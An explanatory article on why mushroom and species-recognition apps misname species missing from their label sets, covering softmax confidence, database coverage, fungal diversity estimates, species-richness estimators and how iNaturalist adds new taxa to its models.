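# Unseen and rare species in automatic species recognition: database coverage, database growth and safe answers

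## How does a species-recognition system work, and what happens when a species is missing from it?

Automatic species recognition is the use of software to identify animals, plants and fungi from photographs. Members of the public use it through phone apps to identify things they find on walks. Ecologists use it to sort pictures from camera traps, which take a photograph when an animal passes, and from light traps, which attract moths at night. Most systems answer every photograph with names from a fixed list, called the label set. This list contains the species for which the developers had enough labelled photographs when they trained the system, and sometimes higher groups such as genera and families.

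Label sets leave out many of the species that live where people use these systems, so users will sometimes photograph a species that the system cannot name. This often matters little, but with mushrooms it can matter a great deal because some people eat what they have identified. Picek, Janoušková and colleagues (2024), in *FungiTastic*, a large collection of Danish fungus records, point out that mistaking a poisonous mushroom for an edible one may kill, while the opposite mistake means at worst that the picker goes home without mushrooms.

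### From photograph to name

The process starts with photographs that people have already identified. In Denmark these come from the Atlas of Danish Fungi, a citizen-science project in which more than 4,000 volunteers have recorded over a million finds. According to *Automatic Fungi Recognition* (Picek, Šulc and colleagues, 2022), a volunteer proposes a species for each find, and other users agree or propose another. The Atlas accepts the name once its reliability score reaches 80 out of 100, or when an expert approves it. The score takes into account how rare the species is, whether the place and season fit, and how often the user has been right before.

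A neural network, a program with millions of adjustable numbers called weights, then learns from the labelled photographs. *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps from image to answer.

The network first turns the image into an embedding, a list of typically a few hundred or a few thousand numbers. This is much shorter than the image itself: a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, consists of about 150,000 values. Similar images have embeddings that lie close together. Training shapes the numbers to help separate the species in the label set, without anyone deciding in advance what each number should represent. They may come to reflect the colour of a mushroom's cap or the spacing of its gills, but also the moss in the background.

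A final layer then computes one score, called a logit, for each species in the label set. It multiplies the numbers in the embedding by that species' own weights and adds up the results. A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and is hard to interpret by itself.

The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. For scores s₁ to sₙ, the probability of species i is

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

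The exponential function exp makes every score positive and stretches the gaps between them. Dividing by the sum makes the results add up to one.

During training, the software compares these probabilities with each photograph's label and adjusts the weights so that the score of the correct species rises relative to the other scores. In this standard procedure, every training photograph shows a species on the list, so the procedure never rewards the network for giving all the names a low score.

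In the Danish app, the phone sends the photograph to a server, which returns the probabilities. The user then sees the ten most likely species and picks one. If there is no user to choose, the system outputs the name with the highest probability.

### Why the answer is always a name on the list

A model of this kind is a closed-set classifier, which means it always outputs one of the names in its label set, whatever the photograph shows. The formula assigns no probability to "none of these", because the probabilities of the listed species already add up to one.

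Suppose a small app has three edible species in its label set: field mushroom, chanterelle and penny bun. A user photographs a young destroying angel, a deadly white mushroom that a beginner can mistake for a field mushroom. The network has no score for the destroying angel, and computes scores of 4, 1 and 0 for the other three species. In the last column of the table, the developers have added the destroying angel to the label set, and it receives a score of 6. All the scores in this example are invented.

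| Species | Score | exp(score) | Probability, three names | Probability, four names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field mushroom | 4 | 54.6 | 93.6% | 11.8% |
| Chanterelle | 1 | 2.7 | 4.7% | 0.6% |
| Penny bun | 0 | 1.0 | 1.7% | 0.2% |
| Destroying angel | 6 | 403.4 | not on the list | 87.4% |

With three names on the list, the edible lookalike, the field mushroom, receives about 94 percent. Adding a fourth name lowers its probability to 12 percent, although the photograph and the field mushroom's score of 4 are the same in both columns. The 94 percent therefore only compares the names on the list. It would be the chance that the mushroom is a field mushroom only if one of the three names had to be right and the model's probabilities were well calibrated, and the user does not know whether any of the three is right.

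A course page at Calvin University compares softmax to a calculation that turns players' skill scores into their chances of winning. A strong favourite among three entrants may still be a poor player, and the odds contain no information about anyone who did not enter. Similarly, a species can get a high softmax probability despite being a poor match, because softmax compares it only with the other species in the system.

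The probabilities also don't show how well an image matches any species in the label set. Subtracting ten from every score in the three-name example gives −6, −9 and −10 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between scores. An image that resembles nothing in the label set can therefore produce the same 94 percent as a good photograph of a field mushroom. In *Collective Decision of One-vs-Rest Networks for Open Set Recognition*, Jang and Kim (2021) attribute the high confidence of ordinary classifiers on unknown images to the way softmax measures how likely one known class is relative to the other known classes, which gives the highest probability to whichever is most similar.

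Replacing softmax does not by itself solve the problem. Some systems instead average the embeddings of each species' training photographs and choose the species whose average is nearest to the new image's embedding. One average is always nearest, so these systems still choose a species when the correct one is missing.

In *Community-aware evaluation and threshold calibration for open-set plankton image recognition* (2026), Chen, Huang and colleagues trained classifiers on some of the categories in three plankton collections and then tested them on categories they had held back. The classifiers were 96 to 98 percent accurate on the known categories. Their average top probability was 0.96 to 0.97 for known categories and 0.69 to 0.82 for unseen ones, depending on the collection. The probabilities therefore carry some information about whether an organism is new to the classifier, and methods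 that flag unseen species build on it. But a user who trusted every answer with a probability of 0.90 or more would have accepted a wrong name for 24 to 50 percent of the images of unseen organisms.

The wrong names also followed a pattern. Images from each missing category mostly received the names of one or a few known categories. In one collection, for example, most images of bivalves were labelled as gastropods. A user in the iNaturalist forum thread *New Computer Vision Model Released* similarly reports that a group not yet included in the platform's model was "more or less 100% misidentified as another species". This is one person's experience with one group, but it is unsurprising given the mechanism. The user found this convenient because predictable errors are easy to find and correct. But for someone who intends to eat what they found, it means that taking another photograph is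 likely to produce the same wrong name.

High confidence on familiar material does not protect a system against error. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) presents a model for British wildlife and reports average confidence of at least 0.95 in every class across 48,165 labelled examples from the collection that supplied the training data. The paper also warns that "a detector can be confidently wrong".

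### How a species comes to be missing

Some species are missing because they are undescribed, meaning that scientists have not yet named them. A developer cannot add such a species to a label set by name, however many photographs of it exist. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025), a test collection for moth recognition, includes 197 photographs from Barro Colorado Island in Panama. They show 133 species outside the label set for the region, and 59 of these are probably undescribed, judging by how far their DNA differs from the nearest match in a reference database.

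A species may have a name but no photographs. The Catalogue of Life, a world checklist, contains over two million species. *Open-Insect* reports that only 65 percent of them have any record in the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, the largest index of species records. The share with usable photographs must be lower, since many records have no image.

A species may also have too few photographs. Developers usually set a minimum number of images per species, because a network learns little from two or three. iNaturalist, a platform where the public uploads and identifies observations, requires at least 100 photographs and 60 observations, according to its page *Which taxa are included in the computer vision suggestions?* If no species in a genus or family qualifies, the platform may train the model on the genus or family instead. The choice of threshold changes the list of species considerably.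 The same Danish atlas has records of about 8,300 species, of which the 2022 project kept 1,604 with more than 30 images each. The main training set of *FungiTastic*, which sets aside species with fewer than five training observations, has 2,829.

Finally, a system may leave out well-photographed species because it was built for another region or another group of organisms. The British camera-trap model has 31 classes. SpeciesNet, a far larger camera-trap system, was trained on more than 60 million images and covers about 2,000 species, but *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) counts it among the systems that cannot identify a species absent from their training data. The same limit affects foragers who use an app abroad and gardeners whose plants come from another continent.

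The user sees a wrong name in all these cases, but the remedies differ. If the species is undescribed, a taxonomist has to describe it, and if it has no pictures, someone has to photograph it. If it has too few photographs to meet the threshold, the developers can lower the threshold or wait for more photographs. If it is outside the system's scope, they can widen the scope.

### Rare species, unseen species and two measures of coverage

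An unseen species has no examples in the training data, while a rare species has a few. A species that is rare in this sense may be common in nature but small, dull or hard to photograph. A closed-set classifier can name a rare species, though often inaccurately, but it has no output for an unseen one. Inclusion thresholds can make a rare species unseen. For example, a species with 99 photographs on iNaturalist has too few to be included in the model's training data.

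How much the gaps matter depends on whether one counts species or finds. Species coverage is the share of a region's species that are in the label set. Encounter coverage is the share of users' finds that belong to species in the label set. Suppose a wood has 100 mushroom species and an app can name 60 of them. If 950 of the 1,000 mushrooms that visitors photograph belong to those 60, species coverage is 60 percent and encounter coverage is 95 percent. Encounter coverage is usually higher because people mostly find common species, which are also the ones with photographs.

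The Danish data show the same gap. In the *FungiTastic* test set for 2023, about 1,000 of the 3,349 recorded species had no examples in the training set, but those species made up only 1,706 of 50,084 finds. Species coverage was therefore about 70 percent and encounter coverage about 97 percent. The 70 percent overstates the label set's coverage because it counts only species that somebody recorded that year. The label set's 2,829 names amount to about a third of the roughly 8,300 species in the Atlas. The 97 percent is based on finds by people who contribute to a mycological atlas in Denmark, and there is no reason to expect the same figure among holidaymakers in Portugal.

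Encounter coverage limits the accuracy of a closed-set classifier, because the classifier is wrong about every find outside its list. In Denmark, only 3 percent of finds are of unseen species, and most errors come from confusion among species on the list. The best model that Picek and colleagues tested on *FungiTastic* named about 75 percent of images of known species correctly. At that rate, roughly one wrong answer in eight would come from a missing species. Many of the harder cases are rare species, which are found more often than unseen ones. *Improving Fungi Prototype Representations for Few-Shot Classification* (2025) attributes roughly 20 percent of confirmed observations to rare or poorly recorded species. Encounter coverage also doesn't show which species are missing, so a label set with 97 percent coverage could still lack a deadly one.

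### Why fungi are harder than birds

A bird can, in principle, be photographed whenever it is present, but a fungus spends most of its life as fine threads in soil or wood. The mushroom that people photograph is only its fruiting body. It may last just a few days and appears only in some seasons and after some weather, so a species can go years without anyone recording it.

A mushroom's appearance also changes quickly. The cap starts as a closed button, then opens and flattens, and it can fade in the sun and darken in the rain. Two photographs of one species may look less alike than photographs of two different species. Photographs also often miss the features needed to identify the species. A picture from above leaves out the gills or pores, and soil can cover the sac at the base of a death cap's stem. Some species can be reliably told apart only by their spores, which require a microscope,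 or by their DNA.

Details of where and when a mushroom was found supply some of the information missing from its picture. Picek and colleagues added the habitat, the month and the material on which the mushroom grew to the input of one *FungiTastic* model, which raised its accuracy by 3.6 percentage points on six genera with many lookalikes.

Published results seem consistent with this. The best accuracies that *FungiTastic* lists are about 93 percent for two bird collections and 75 to 80 percent for two collections of Danish fungi. The fungus collections contain many more species, which makes identification harder for any kind of organism. But the best accuracy listed for a plant collection with 1,081 species is 92 percent, so the number of species probably does not fully explain the difference between birds and fungi.

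Hidden features also make missing species harder to notice. If a photograph does not show what distinguishes an unseen species from its known lookalike, their embeddings may overlap. Van den Bergh and colleagues note that no later processing of the network's output can then tell them apart.

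## Why is it so hard to cover every mushroom in a region?

An app can only recognise every mushroom in a region if somebody knows which species grow there and the developers have correctly named photographs of each one. Denmark is probably the best-studied country in the world for fungi, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Up to 100 new species a year* (2021). Yet Danish volunteers still find dozens of species a year that nobody had recorded there before. More than half of the species they had photographed by the end of 2023 had fewer than five photographed finds two years earlier.

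### How many fungi are there?

Taxonomists have described only a small part of the world's fungi. *Fungal diversity revisited* (Hawksworth and Lücking, 2017) estimates the total at 2.2 to 3.8 million species. *Pushing the Frontiers of Biodiversity Research* (Niskanen, Lücking and colleagues, 2023) revised this to between 2 and 3 million, with a best estimate of 2.5 million. Taxonomists had by then described about 155,000 species, roughly 6 percent of the best estimate. The number of accepted species has since reached 165,000, according to *Thirty novel fungal lineages* (2025).

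Nobody can count undescribed species directly, so these totals are extrapolations. One common method multiplies the number of plant species by an assumed number of fungi per plant species. Niskanen and colleagues assume five in temperate regions and 3.5 in the tropics. With 390,000 known plant species, a third of them outside the tropics, this gives

130,000 × 5 + 260,000 × 3.5 = 1,560,000

Adding groups of fungi that the method largely misses brings the total to about 2.2 million. Hawksworth and Lücking had reached their upper estimate of 3.8 million using the same method with a higher ratio.

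Another method uses DNA from soil. Researchers cluster similar sequences and count each cluster as a species. Such studies have estimated up to 6.3 million species, and one extrapolation gives more than 19 million. Niskanen and colleagues argue that these counts are too high because sequencing errors and ordinary variation within a species create extra clusters. Dividing by their correction factor of 3.8 reduces the 6.3 million to about 1.7 million.

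After corrections like these and additions for missing groups, most published estimates fall between 1.5 and 3.2 million species. This agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than agreement between independent studies would be, because the same authors chose all the corrections. Not all other mycologists have adopted the narrower range. *Should describing a new species be science or data release?* (2026) still gives 2.2 to 13.2 million.

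The plant method is even less reliable for a single region. Niskanen and colleagues list ratios of fungal to plant species between 2.5 and 5.1 for Japan, the United States, Canada, Germany and France. For the United Kingdom, the ratio is 9 if only native plants are counted and 2.6 if introduced ones are included. For a region with 1,000 plant species, these ratios give estimates from 2,500 to 9,000 fungal species.

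Database builders also cannot wait for taxonomists to describe every species. Niskanen and colleagues put the current rate at about 2,000 new species a year, and *Fungal diversity, evolution, and classification* gives about 3,000. At those rates, describing the rest of an estimated 2.5 million fungal species would take roughly 800 to 1,200 years.

These numbers exaggerate the problem for an app, because most of the missing species are of no use to a mushroom picker. Yeasts, moulds and many plant parasites never produce anything a walker would photograph. But the gap also includes groups that people pick. Ectomycorrhizal fungi, which live in partnership with tree roots, include chanterelles, penny buns and the death cap. SPUN's *Mysterious fungi*, a summary by an organisation that maps underground fungi, reports that scientists know 83 percent of ectomycorrhizal fungi only from DNA sequences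 that match no named species. Many of these sequences come from Southeast Asia and parts of South America and Africa, so the problem is probably smaller in a Danish beech wood than in a forest in Borneo.

### What a national list contains

A national checklist contains the species that people have found and identified in a country. It leaves out species that nobody has noticed yet, and it may include some that have since disappeared or that somebody misidentified.

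A five-year search lengthened Denmark's list of basidiomycetes, the group to which most mushrooms belong, by 7 percent. *How citizen science boosted primary knowledge on fungal biodiversity in Denmark* (Heilmann-Clausen, Bruun and colleagues, 2019) describes this search, which was the first period of the Atlas of Danish Fungi, from 2009 to 2013. Volunteers and professionals collected more than 235,000 records of basidiomycetes with fruiting bodies. They found 197 species that were new to Denmark, and at least 15 of these appeared to be new to science. The 7 percent increase implies that the list grew from about 2,800 species to about 3,000.

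The University of Copenhagen reported in 2021 that volunteers were still finding 50 to 100 species new to Denmark each year. A significant share were large fungi, which are easy to spot in a wood. Jacob Heilmann-Clausen, who leads the Atlas, had expected the list of large fungi to be nearly complete when the project began, and was surprised by how many were still missing.

Most of the new species had probably been in Denmark all along. Heilmann-Clausen and colleagues found a surplus of northern species among them, whereas a warming climate should have brought mainly southern ones. Species with inconspicuous or underground fruiting bodies were over-represented both among the new species and among those recorded before 2009 but not found again during the project. This suggests that such species go in and out of the records mainly because they are hard to see. Heilmann-Clausen and colleagues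 attribute the growth of the list to the amount of searching and to better taxonomic knowledge.

Some unrecorded species turn up in ordinary places. In 2018 a volunteer, Kirsten Munch Pontoppidan, found a reddish-brown mushroom in a spruce plantation on the island of Funen. It turned out to be an unrecorded species of *Cortinarius*, a large genus known as webcaps. The species has also turned up in Norway, and its closest relative grows in North America. When the University of Copenhagen wrote about it three years after the Funen find, it still had no scientific name.

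New species also arrive in a region. *Aureoboletus projectellus*, an American bolete, appeared on the Baltic coast at the start of this century. Pietras, Robak and colleagues (2025), in *Does a citizen science project describe the biogeography of exotic Aureoboletus projectellus*, collected 274 questionnaires about it in Poland. Local people had soon begun to gather it for food, and enthusiasts travelled from all over the country to pick it. The answers also revealed many new sites far inland. An app with a complete list of Polish boletes from the 1990s would have lacked this mushroom, even though many Poles were now gathering it to eat.

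In Denmark, local species lists were much less complete than the national one. While the national list grew by 7 percent, the average number of species known from a 10 by 10 kilometre square rose by about 75 percent, from 125 to 218. An app that uses local records to narrow down its answers will often rule out species that grow nearby.

Outside northern Europe, the checklists are usually worse. According to *Diverse, Cryptic, and Undescribed*, a study of club and coral fungi in a temperate Australian forest, at least 75 percent of Australia's fungal species have no name. Many of the others have the name of a Northern Hemisphere species because they resemble it. A checklist may therefore include an Australian species, and a database may have photographs of it, under the name of a different species from Europe.

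### When one name covers several species

A checklist can also change without anyone finding a new mushroom. Taxonomists sometimes discover that a familiar species is really a complex, a group of species so similar that people had treated them as one. They then split it, usually based on DNA and sometimes also on microscopic features.

*Gliophorus irrigatus*, the slimy waxcap, is a small greyish mushroom of old grassland. *Revisions to the Gliophorus irrigatus complex* (Harries, Blencowe and colleagues, 2026) revised the group around it and described four new species. Suppose a database held 200 photographs under the old name. Some of them may now show one of the other species, and unless the finder kept a dried specimen, there may be no way to tell which. The developers can keep the old name for the whole group, which is accurate but leaves one entry covering several species, or they can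 discard the uncertain photographs and start again with a few confirmed ones.

It is hard to say how often one recognised mushroom species turns out to be several. Among presumed single species that closer study had split, Hawksworth and Lücking found a weighted average of 11.3 actual species for each presumed one, according to Niskanen and colleagues. Applying this figure to every name in an app would be a mistake, since researchers presumably choose to study names they already suspect of covering several species. But even a small ratio matters. If 3,000 recognised mushrooms hid only one extra species for every five names, the list would be missing 600 species.

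Some old records are also hard to classify. The French national database contains about a million fungal records, and *Unravelling the French National Fungal Database* reports that the compilers could not assign 5.1 percent of them to a satisfactory taxonomic position. These records would need review before anyone could use them to label a photograph.

Lookalikes also limit how well volunteers can check each other's labels. Several people who agree on a name from the same picture may all be misled by the same missing feature. The Danish reliability score's allowance for rarity makes sense because most unusual proposals by beginners are wrong, but it probably also makes it easier for a rare species to be mislabeled as a common one.

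DNA provides a stronger check. Picek and colleagues' *FungiTastic* includes a separate test set of 2,041 DNA-sequenced observations covering 725 species. The ordinary test set has 48,378 observations of 2,336 species, so the DNA set has less than a third as many species and about 4 percent as many observations. To identify a species from a sequence, someone still has to compare it with reference sequences from correctly named specimens and decide how much difference to allow within a species. Niskanen and colleagues note that studies often group sequences that are 97 or 98 percent identical, although the boundary between species is frequently at 99 percent or higher. They recommend combining DNA with appearance and distribution.

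When species look the same in every photograph, an app can still name the species complex they belong to, which is enough for many purposes. Naming the complex does not count as recognising each species in it.

### Which Danish species have photographs?

In October 2021, the Global Biodiversity Information Facility held 955,392 records from the Danish atlas, with 504,165 images, according to Picek and colleagues. At least 47% of the records therefore had no image.

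*FungiTastic* shows what the photographed part of a region's mushrooms looks like. It contains about 350,000 observations, which volunteers collected over some 20 years up to the end of 2023. The developers trained their models on finds up to the end of 2021 and tested them on those from 2022 and 2023.

The dataset's main training set has 2,829 species. A second set, for experiments with rare species, has another 2,427, each with fewer than five training observations. The data for 2022 and 2023 include 1,678 "unknown" species, meaning species that were not in the main training set. These three numbers add up to 6,934, but the appendix by Picek and colleagues gives a total of only 6,034 distinct species.

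The extra 900 must be species that fall into two groups. The main training set has no species in common with the other two, so the overlap consists of species that had one to four finds by the end of 2021 and then turned up again. Subtracting them gives four groups that do add up:

| Photographed finds by the end of 2021 | In the "unknown" data for 2022–23? | Species |
|---|---|---|
| Five or more | No | 2,829 |
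| One to four | No | 1,527 |
| One to four | Yes | 900 |
| None | Yes | 778 |
| Total | | 6,034 |

The dataset's website, BohemianVRA's *Open-set Classification*, describes the unknown species as first observed in 2022 or 2023. By this count, only 778 of the 1,678 were. All 1,678 are unseen species to a model trained on the main set, but the difference is useful to the developers because they already have at least one older photograph of each of the other 900.

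The finds of 2022 resemble those of 2023. Volunteers photographed 3,360 species, and 1,053 of them were missing from the main training set, but the missing species accounted for only 3.9 percent of the finds.

Some species do not appear in the table at all. The Atlas has records of about 8,300 species, some 2,300 more than the dataset. This difference is approximate because the two figures come from different years and Picek and colleagues used only selected observations. Still, many Danish species are probably on the list but have few or no usable pictures.

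The number of species counted as missing depends on the label set. In *Overview of FungiCLEF 2024*, Picek, Šulc and Matas (2024) describe a competition that used the earlier, shorter Danish list of 1,604 species. They tested the entrants' models partly on Danish finds and gave entrants validation data from 2022, in which they count 1,629 unknown species, compared with 1,053 for the same year in *FungiTastic*. The fungi were largely the same, and the difference comes mainly from the shorter list.

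The competition's figures for 2022 contain an error. The overview gives a total of 3,299 species, with 1,084 known and 1,629 unknown, but those two groups add up to only 2,713. The total seems likely to be right, because *FungiTastic* has a similar one. If so, at least 1,695 species were unknown, since the training list had only 1,604. Either way, more of that year's species were missing from the list than were on it.

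In the overview's test data, the share of unknown species rises with the number of finds. Among 215 finds from a Czech app, 43 of 137 species were unknown, or 31 percent. The share was 43 percent among 22,197 Danish finds and at least 51 percent among the 45,021 finds from 2022. A small sample mostly contains common species, and rare ones only appear as the number of finds grows, which is why a model trained on Danish fungi had its best species coverage in the Czech Republic. Measured species coverage therefore depends on how long people have been looking.

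### Estimating the species nobody has found yet

Ecologists plot the number of species found against the number of finds in a graph called a species accumulation curve. The curve rises steeply at first, when almost every find is a new species, and flattens as people keep finding the same ones. If it became completely level, the species list would be complete.

Heilmann-Clausen and colleagues report that the number of species of large fungi known from Denmark has grown exponentially over the past hundred years, and they conclude that a full overview is still far off. The number of people searching has also grown, so the species count must rise less steeply when plotted against the number of records than against time. During the first Atlas period, the number of records more than doubled, from about 195,000 to over 430,000, but the species list grew by only 7 percent. This is what one would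 expect if the curve is levelling off but has not yet reached its maximum.

Two simple formulas estimate how much is missing. Both use the number of species found exactly once (f₁), and one also uses the number found exactly twice (f₂).

The Chao1 estimate, named after the statistician Anne Chao, is

estimated number of species = species observed + f₁² / (2f₂)

A sample with many species found once and few found twice probably missed many others. Suppose there are S equally common species, and each turns up λ times on average. If finds are random, the expected numbers of species found zero times, once and twice are S·e^(−λ), S·λ·e^(−λ) and S·λ²·e^(−λ)/2. The square of the second expression, divided by twice the third, equals the first, which is the number of missed species. In nature some species are much rarer than others, and the formula then tends to underestimate how many were missed,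 so its result is best read as a minimum.

The Good-Turing estimate, which goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, answers a different question, namely how likely the next find is to be a species not yet on the list. For n finds the estimate is

chance of a new species = f₁ / n

If we remove one find at random from a collection of n finds, its species is missing from the rest when that species was found only once. This happens in f₁ cases out of n, where f₁ is the number of species found exactly once.

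Suppose volunteers in a region photograph 10,000 mushrooms and identify 600 species. They find 150 of the species once and 50 twice. The Chao1 estimator adds 150² / (2 × 50) = 225 unseen species, which makes 825 in total, so at least 27 percent of the species are missing from the database. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next find belongs to a missing species is 150 / 10,000, or 1.5 percent, so probably only one or two of the next 100 finds will.

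The last few species take so long to cover because each is found so rarely. If 225 missing species together make up 1.5 percent of finds, each turns up about once in 15,000 finds on average. The next table continues the example under the favourable assumption that all missing species are equally common.

| Total finds | Species found | Species still missing | Chance that the next find is new |
|---|---|---|---|
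| 10,000 | 600 | 225 | 1.5% |
| 20,000 | 709 | 116 | 0.8% |
| 40,000 | 795 | 30 | 0.2% |
| 90,000 | 824 | 1 | under 0.01% |

Covering the missing quarter takes eight times as much work as covering the first three quarters. In reality it would take even more, because some of the missing species are much rarer than average.

Both formulas assume that finds are independent random draws from a fixed set of species, and that every identification is correct. Mushroom records violate all of these assumptions to some degree. Several photographs may come from the same patch of wood on the same afternoon. Picek and colleagues acknowledge that frequently visited areas and collectors' preferences affect which species appear in *FungiTastic*. Misidentifications are a particular problem because a single one can add a species with only one find, which raises both estimates. And a species that did not fruit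 during the survey, or that fruits underground where nobody digs, is missing from the counts the formulas use.

The Danish *FungiTastic* collection allows a rough test. By the end of 2021 it had 251,177 finds of 5,256 species. The published totals do not include f₁ and f₂, but they limit the possible values. The 2,427 species with fewer than five finds have 4,293 finds between them. *Few-Shot Fungi Classification with Prototypical Networks Using Multiple Pretrained Embedding Models* (Etheredge, 2025), the winning entry in a 2025 competition on these species, reports that most of them have a single observation, so f₁ lies between about 1,200 and 1,800. This gives a Good-Turing estimate of 0.5 to 0.7 percent and a Chao1 estimate of at least 830 species still to photograph.

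Over the next two years, volunteers photographed 778 species for the first time. Each accounts for at least one find, so together they made up at least 0.8 percent of the 97,534 finds in that period, slightly more than the highest value the Good-Turing formula allows. In only two years, the count of new species also nearly reached the Chao1 minimum for unseen species, so the true number was probably well above that minimum. One likely reason is that the sampling had changed. According to the University of Copenhagen, the number of people using the Atlas quadrupled between 2018 and 2021, and new users search different woods and have different habits. Changes in taxonomy may also have contributed.

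These estimates apply to people who record fungi for an atlas. Developers of a foraging app would have to make their own estimates from their users' finds.

### What apps claim, and what they could claim

Commercial apps have covered far fewer species than the research datasets. In October 2021 Picek and colleagues looked up the stated number of species recognised by several popular mushroom apps. The table compares these numbers with the roughly 3,000 basidiomycetes with fruiting bodies on Denmark's national list after the first Atlas period, and with the 8,300 fungi of all kinds in the Atlas.

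| App | Species stated in 2021 | Share of 3,000 basidiomycetes | Share of 8,300 fungi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms App | 210 | 7% | 3% |
| Mushroomizer | 530 | 18% | 6% |
| Mushroom Identificator | 900 | 30% | 11% |
| Picture Mushroom | none stated | | |

The percentages are upper limits because they assume every species in the app grows in Denmark. Three of the four apps had more than a million downloads each, and the ratings were good, between 4.2 and 4.3 out of 5. Users evidently did not mind or did not notice the short species lists. We would expect this if most finds belong to common species, or if people cannot tell when an answer is wrong.

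Between January and October 2021, users of the Danish recognition tool submitted 14,391 finds with validated names, covering 999 species. Even the longest of the developers' lists from that year would have been too short to include them all, though developers may have extended their lists since.

A short list is a more serious problem for poisonous species. In *Extremely unreliable!*, a Chinese news report on identifying mushrooms with AI (Zhang, 2026), the mushroom researcher Liu Yu says that about 4,000 species of large fungi have been recorded in China. The literature lists 400 to 600 of them as poisonous. An app with 210 species could not include all the poisonous ones, even if it left out every edible mushroom.

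The number of species alone is a poor basis for judging an app, and a claim to cover "every mushroom in this region" is worse because nobody can check it. A checkable claim would name the region and the kind of fungi covered, since Denmark has 3,000 or 8,300 species depending on what one counts. It would also cite a specific edition of a checklist and state how many of its species are in the label set. It would list names that stand for a genus or an unresolved complex separately, because a single entry could otherwise be counted as a dozen species.

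The developers would also need to say how many photographs each species has and how they confirmed the labels. For encounter coverage, they would need to describe the finds used to calculate it, including who made them, where, and in which years. They should also list the region's poisonous species that the app cannot name, because an app with a high coverage percentage can still miss dangerous species.

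The main label set in *FungiTastic* contains 2,829 of the 6,034 species in the Danish dataset up to the end of 2023, and species in that set made up about 97 percent of encounters that year. Anyone with the data can verify both numbers. A statement of coverage based on them needs a date, because the Danish checklist grows by 50 to 100 species a year and the statement will be out of date within a season.

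## How do species enter a recognition database, and how fast do databases grow?

A species enters a recognition database when developers train a new model after enough people have photographed the species and agreed on its name. iNaturalist publishes figures for most of its new models. Its model grew from almost 25,000 taxa (named groups, usually species but sometimes genera or families) in March 2020 to 112,613 in January 2026, or by about 15,000 a year. Few of the added taxa are fungi.

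### From first photograph to suggested name

*Macrolepiota macilenta* is a North American relative of the parasol mushroom. Taxonomists had only just published its name in spring 2024, so iNaturalist's model did not include it and suggested a European species for American finds.

On iNaturalist, a find starts as an observation, a record of one organism at one place and time, usually with photographs. The observer can propose a name, often one that the model suggested, or leave the name blank. Other users then add identifications. If they support the same species, that species becomes the observation's Community ID, and the observation can reach Research Grade, the site's top quality label.

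iNaturalist created an entry for *M. macilenta* on 26 April 2024. Soon afterwards a user reported that it had more than 400 Research Grade observations. Most were presumably older finds that people had renamed.

That is well above the threshold of 100 photographs and 60 observations. iNaturalist takes at most five photographs from each observation. Twenty observations with five photographs each would therefore reach 100 photographs but fall short of 60 observations, and 60 observations with one photograph each would fall short of 100 photographs. The observations need not be Research Grade, but those with a matching Community ID get priority. The developers also set aside some photographs for testing, and these must have a Community ID.

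In practice, 100 photographs are often not enough for a species to be added. One user checked the plants that iNaturalist added in early 2024. The plant with the fewest observations had 60 observations and 209 photographs. Several species with up to 120 photographs were still missing.

*M. macilenta* was not included in the next model, version 2.13, despite its 400 observations. The developers released that version on 16 May 2024 but had exported its data on 31 March, before the species had an entry. In *New Computer Vision Model (v2.13) with 1,656 new taxa*, the staff member loarie (2024) told the user to expect the species in version 2.14. That model used data from 12 May and came out in the summer, after a delay.

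A model is usually released one to two months after its data are exported, so a mushroom can be missing from the suggestions for a whole season. The model released on 7 January 2026 used data exported on 16 November 2025 (loarie, 2026, *Updated computer vision model and geomodel with over 1,000 new taxa*). A northern mushroom that reached the threshold in October would have appeared among the suggestions in January, when few people pick mushrooms.

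Models stored on phones can lag further behind. Suggestions from iNaturalist's server always use the newest model, but the apps use a stored model for live suggestions. In January 2026, when the server had version 2.27, iNaturalist (2026) updated the stored model in its new app from version 2.17 to 2.20. iNaturalist's *Journal archives for January 2025* (2025) lists 95,903 taxa for version 2.17 on the server, nearly 17,000 fewer than version 2.27 had. In July, iNaturalist (2026) moved the stored model to a slightly simplified version 2.30.

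The gap used to be larger. In August 2022, Seek, iNaturalist's simpler identification app, still used the March 2020 model for its camera suggestions, although the server model had more than twice as many taxa. The species that iNaturalist can name may therefore depend on which of its apps someone uses.

### Adding a name to a trained model

The most thorough way to add species is to retrain the whole network, which adjusts all its weights, but this is slow. iNaturalist's March 2020 model took 4.5 months to train on 12 million photographs. New software cut the time to 2.5 months for the 2021 model, even though it was trained on nearly 21 million photographs. A later run with 60,000 taxa and 30 million photographs took about nine months. By then its species list was out of date, so iNaturalist never released that model and used it only as a base for others.

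Since August 2022, iNaturalist has mostly retrained only the last layer, which turns an embedding into one score per species. The developers freeze nearly all the other weights, so a photograph's embedding stays almost the same from one release to the next. If an embedding has 1,000 numbers, each new species adds about 1,000 weights to the last layer. Training the last layer takes much less work than adjusting the whole network, so iNaturalist could plan a release every month instead of two a year.

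However, the frozen layers only detect features that were useful for the older species. iNaturalist (2022) compares this to someone who has studied cars and must tell two pickup trucks apart without learning anything new about trucks. If a new mushroom differs from its lookalike in a detail that the frozen layers do not detect, more photographs of it will not help until the next full retraining.

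A comparison from February 2023 suggests that the base matters. For that month's release, the developers prepared one model on the old base and one on the new base, and the second did significantly better, according to iNaturalist's *A new Computer Vision Model (v2.1) including 1,770 new taxa*. However, the new base had also gone through its training photographs 200 times instead of 80, so some of the gain may come from longer training.

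A third method, for systems that choose the species with the nearest average embedding, needs no training. The developers run the new species' photographs through the existing network and store the average of the resulting embeddings. They could add a mushroom on the day its first confirmed photographs arrive and update the average with each later one. But if the first three photographs all show young mushrooms with closed caps, the average will be a poor match for mature mushrooms.

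Further training can also make a network worse at recognising species it already knew, which is called catastrophic forgetting. If developers continued training with photographs of only the new species, an old species would never be the correct answer, so its score would keep falling and the model would soon mistake old species for new ones. The usual remedy is to mix in photographs of the old species. According to *Some thoughts on ML accuracy*, iNaturalist selects up to 1,000 photographs of each of its taxa for every monthly training run.

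Stored averages avoid this problem as long as the network stays the same. If the developers retrain the network, the embeddings change and they have to recompute every average.

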